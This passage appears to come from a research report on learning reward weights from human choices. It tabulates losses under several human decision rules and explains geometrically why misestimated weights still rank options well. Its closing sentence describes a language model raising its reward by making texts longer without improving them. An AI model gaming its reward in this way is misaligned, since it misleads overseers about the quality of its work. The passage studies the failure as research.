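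The table shows the reward lost by using the learned weights to pick the best of five candidates. Average losses are fractions of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, and worst-case losses are fractions of the largest possible difference.

| Rule for hard choices | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
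| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. People who followed their most important feature made it look more important than it was in 38 of 40 runs, and people who favoured candidates like themselves pulled the weights towards their own traits in 35 of 40. Even so, decisions were on average nearly as good as with the true weights.

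This supports a common defence of simple models, that a wrong account of human choice can still rank options well enough. Much of the reason is geometric. Suppose the features vary independently and normally with equal spread, and a learner picks the highest-scoring of many options using weights that are off by an angle θ. The learner then gets cos θ times the improvement that the true weights would give. An error of 10° loses only 1.5% of that improvement. The 35° error in the length example loses 18%, even though it ranks about one pair in five wrongly.

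The defence is weaker when the options aren't chosen at random. The worst-case losses occur when the candidates differ mainly along the direction the learner got wrong, and training against a reward tends to produce such candidates. In the length example, a language model that can no longer improve the quality of its texts can still raise its reward by making them longer.
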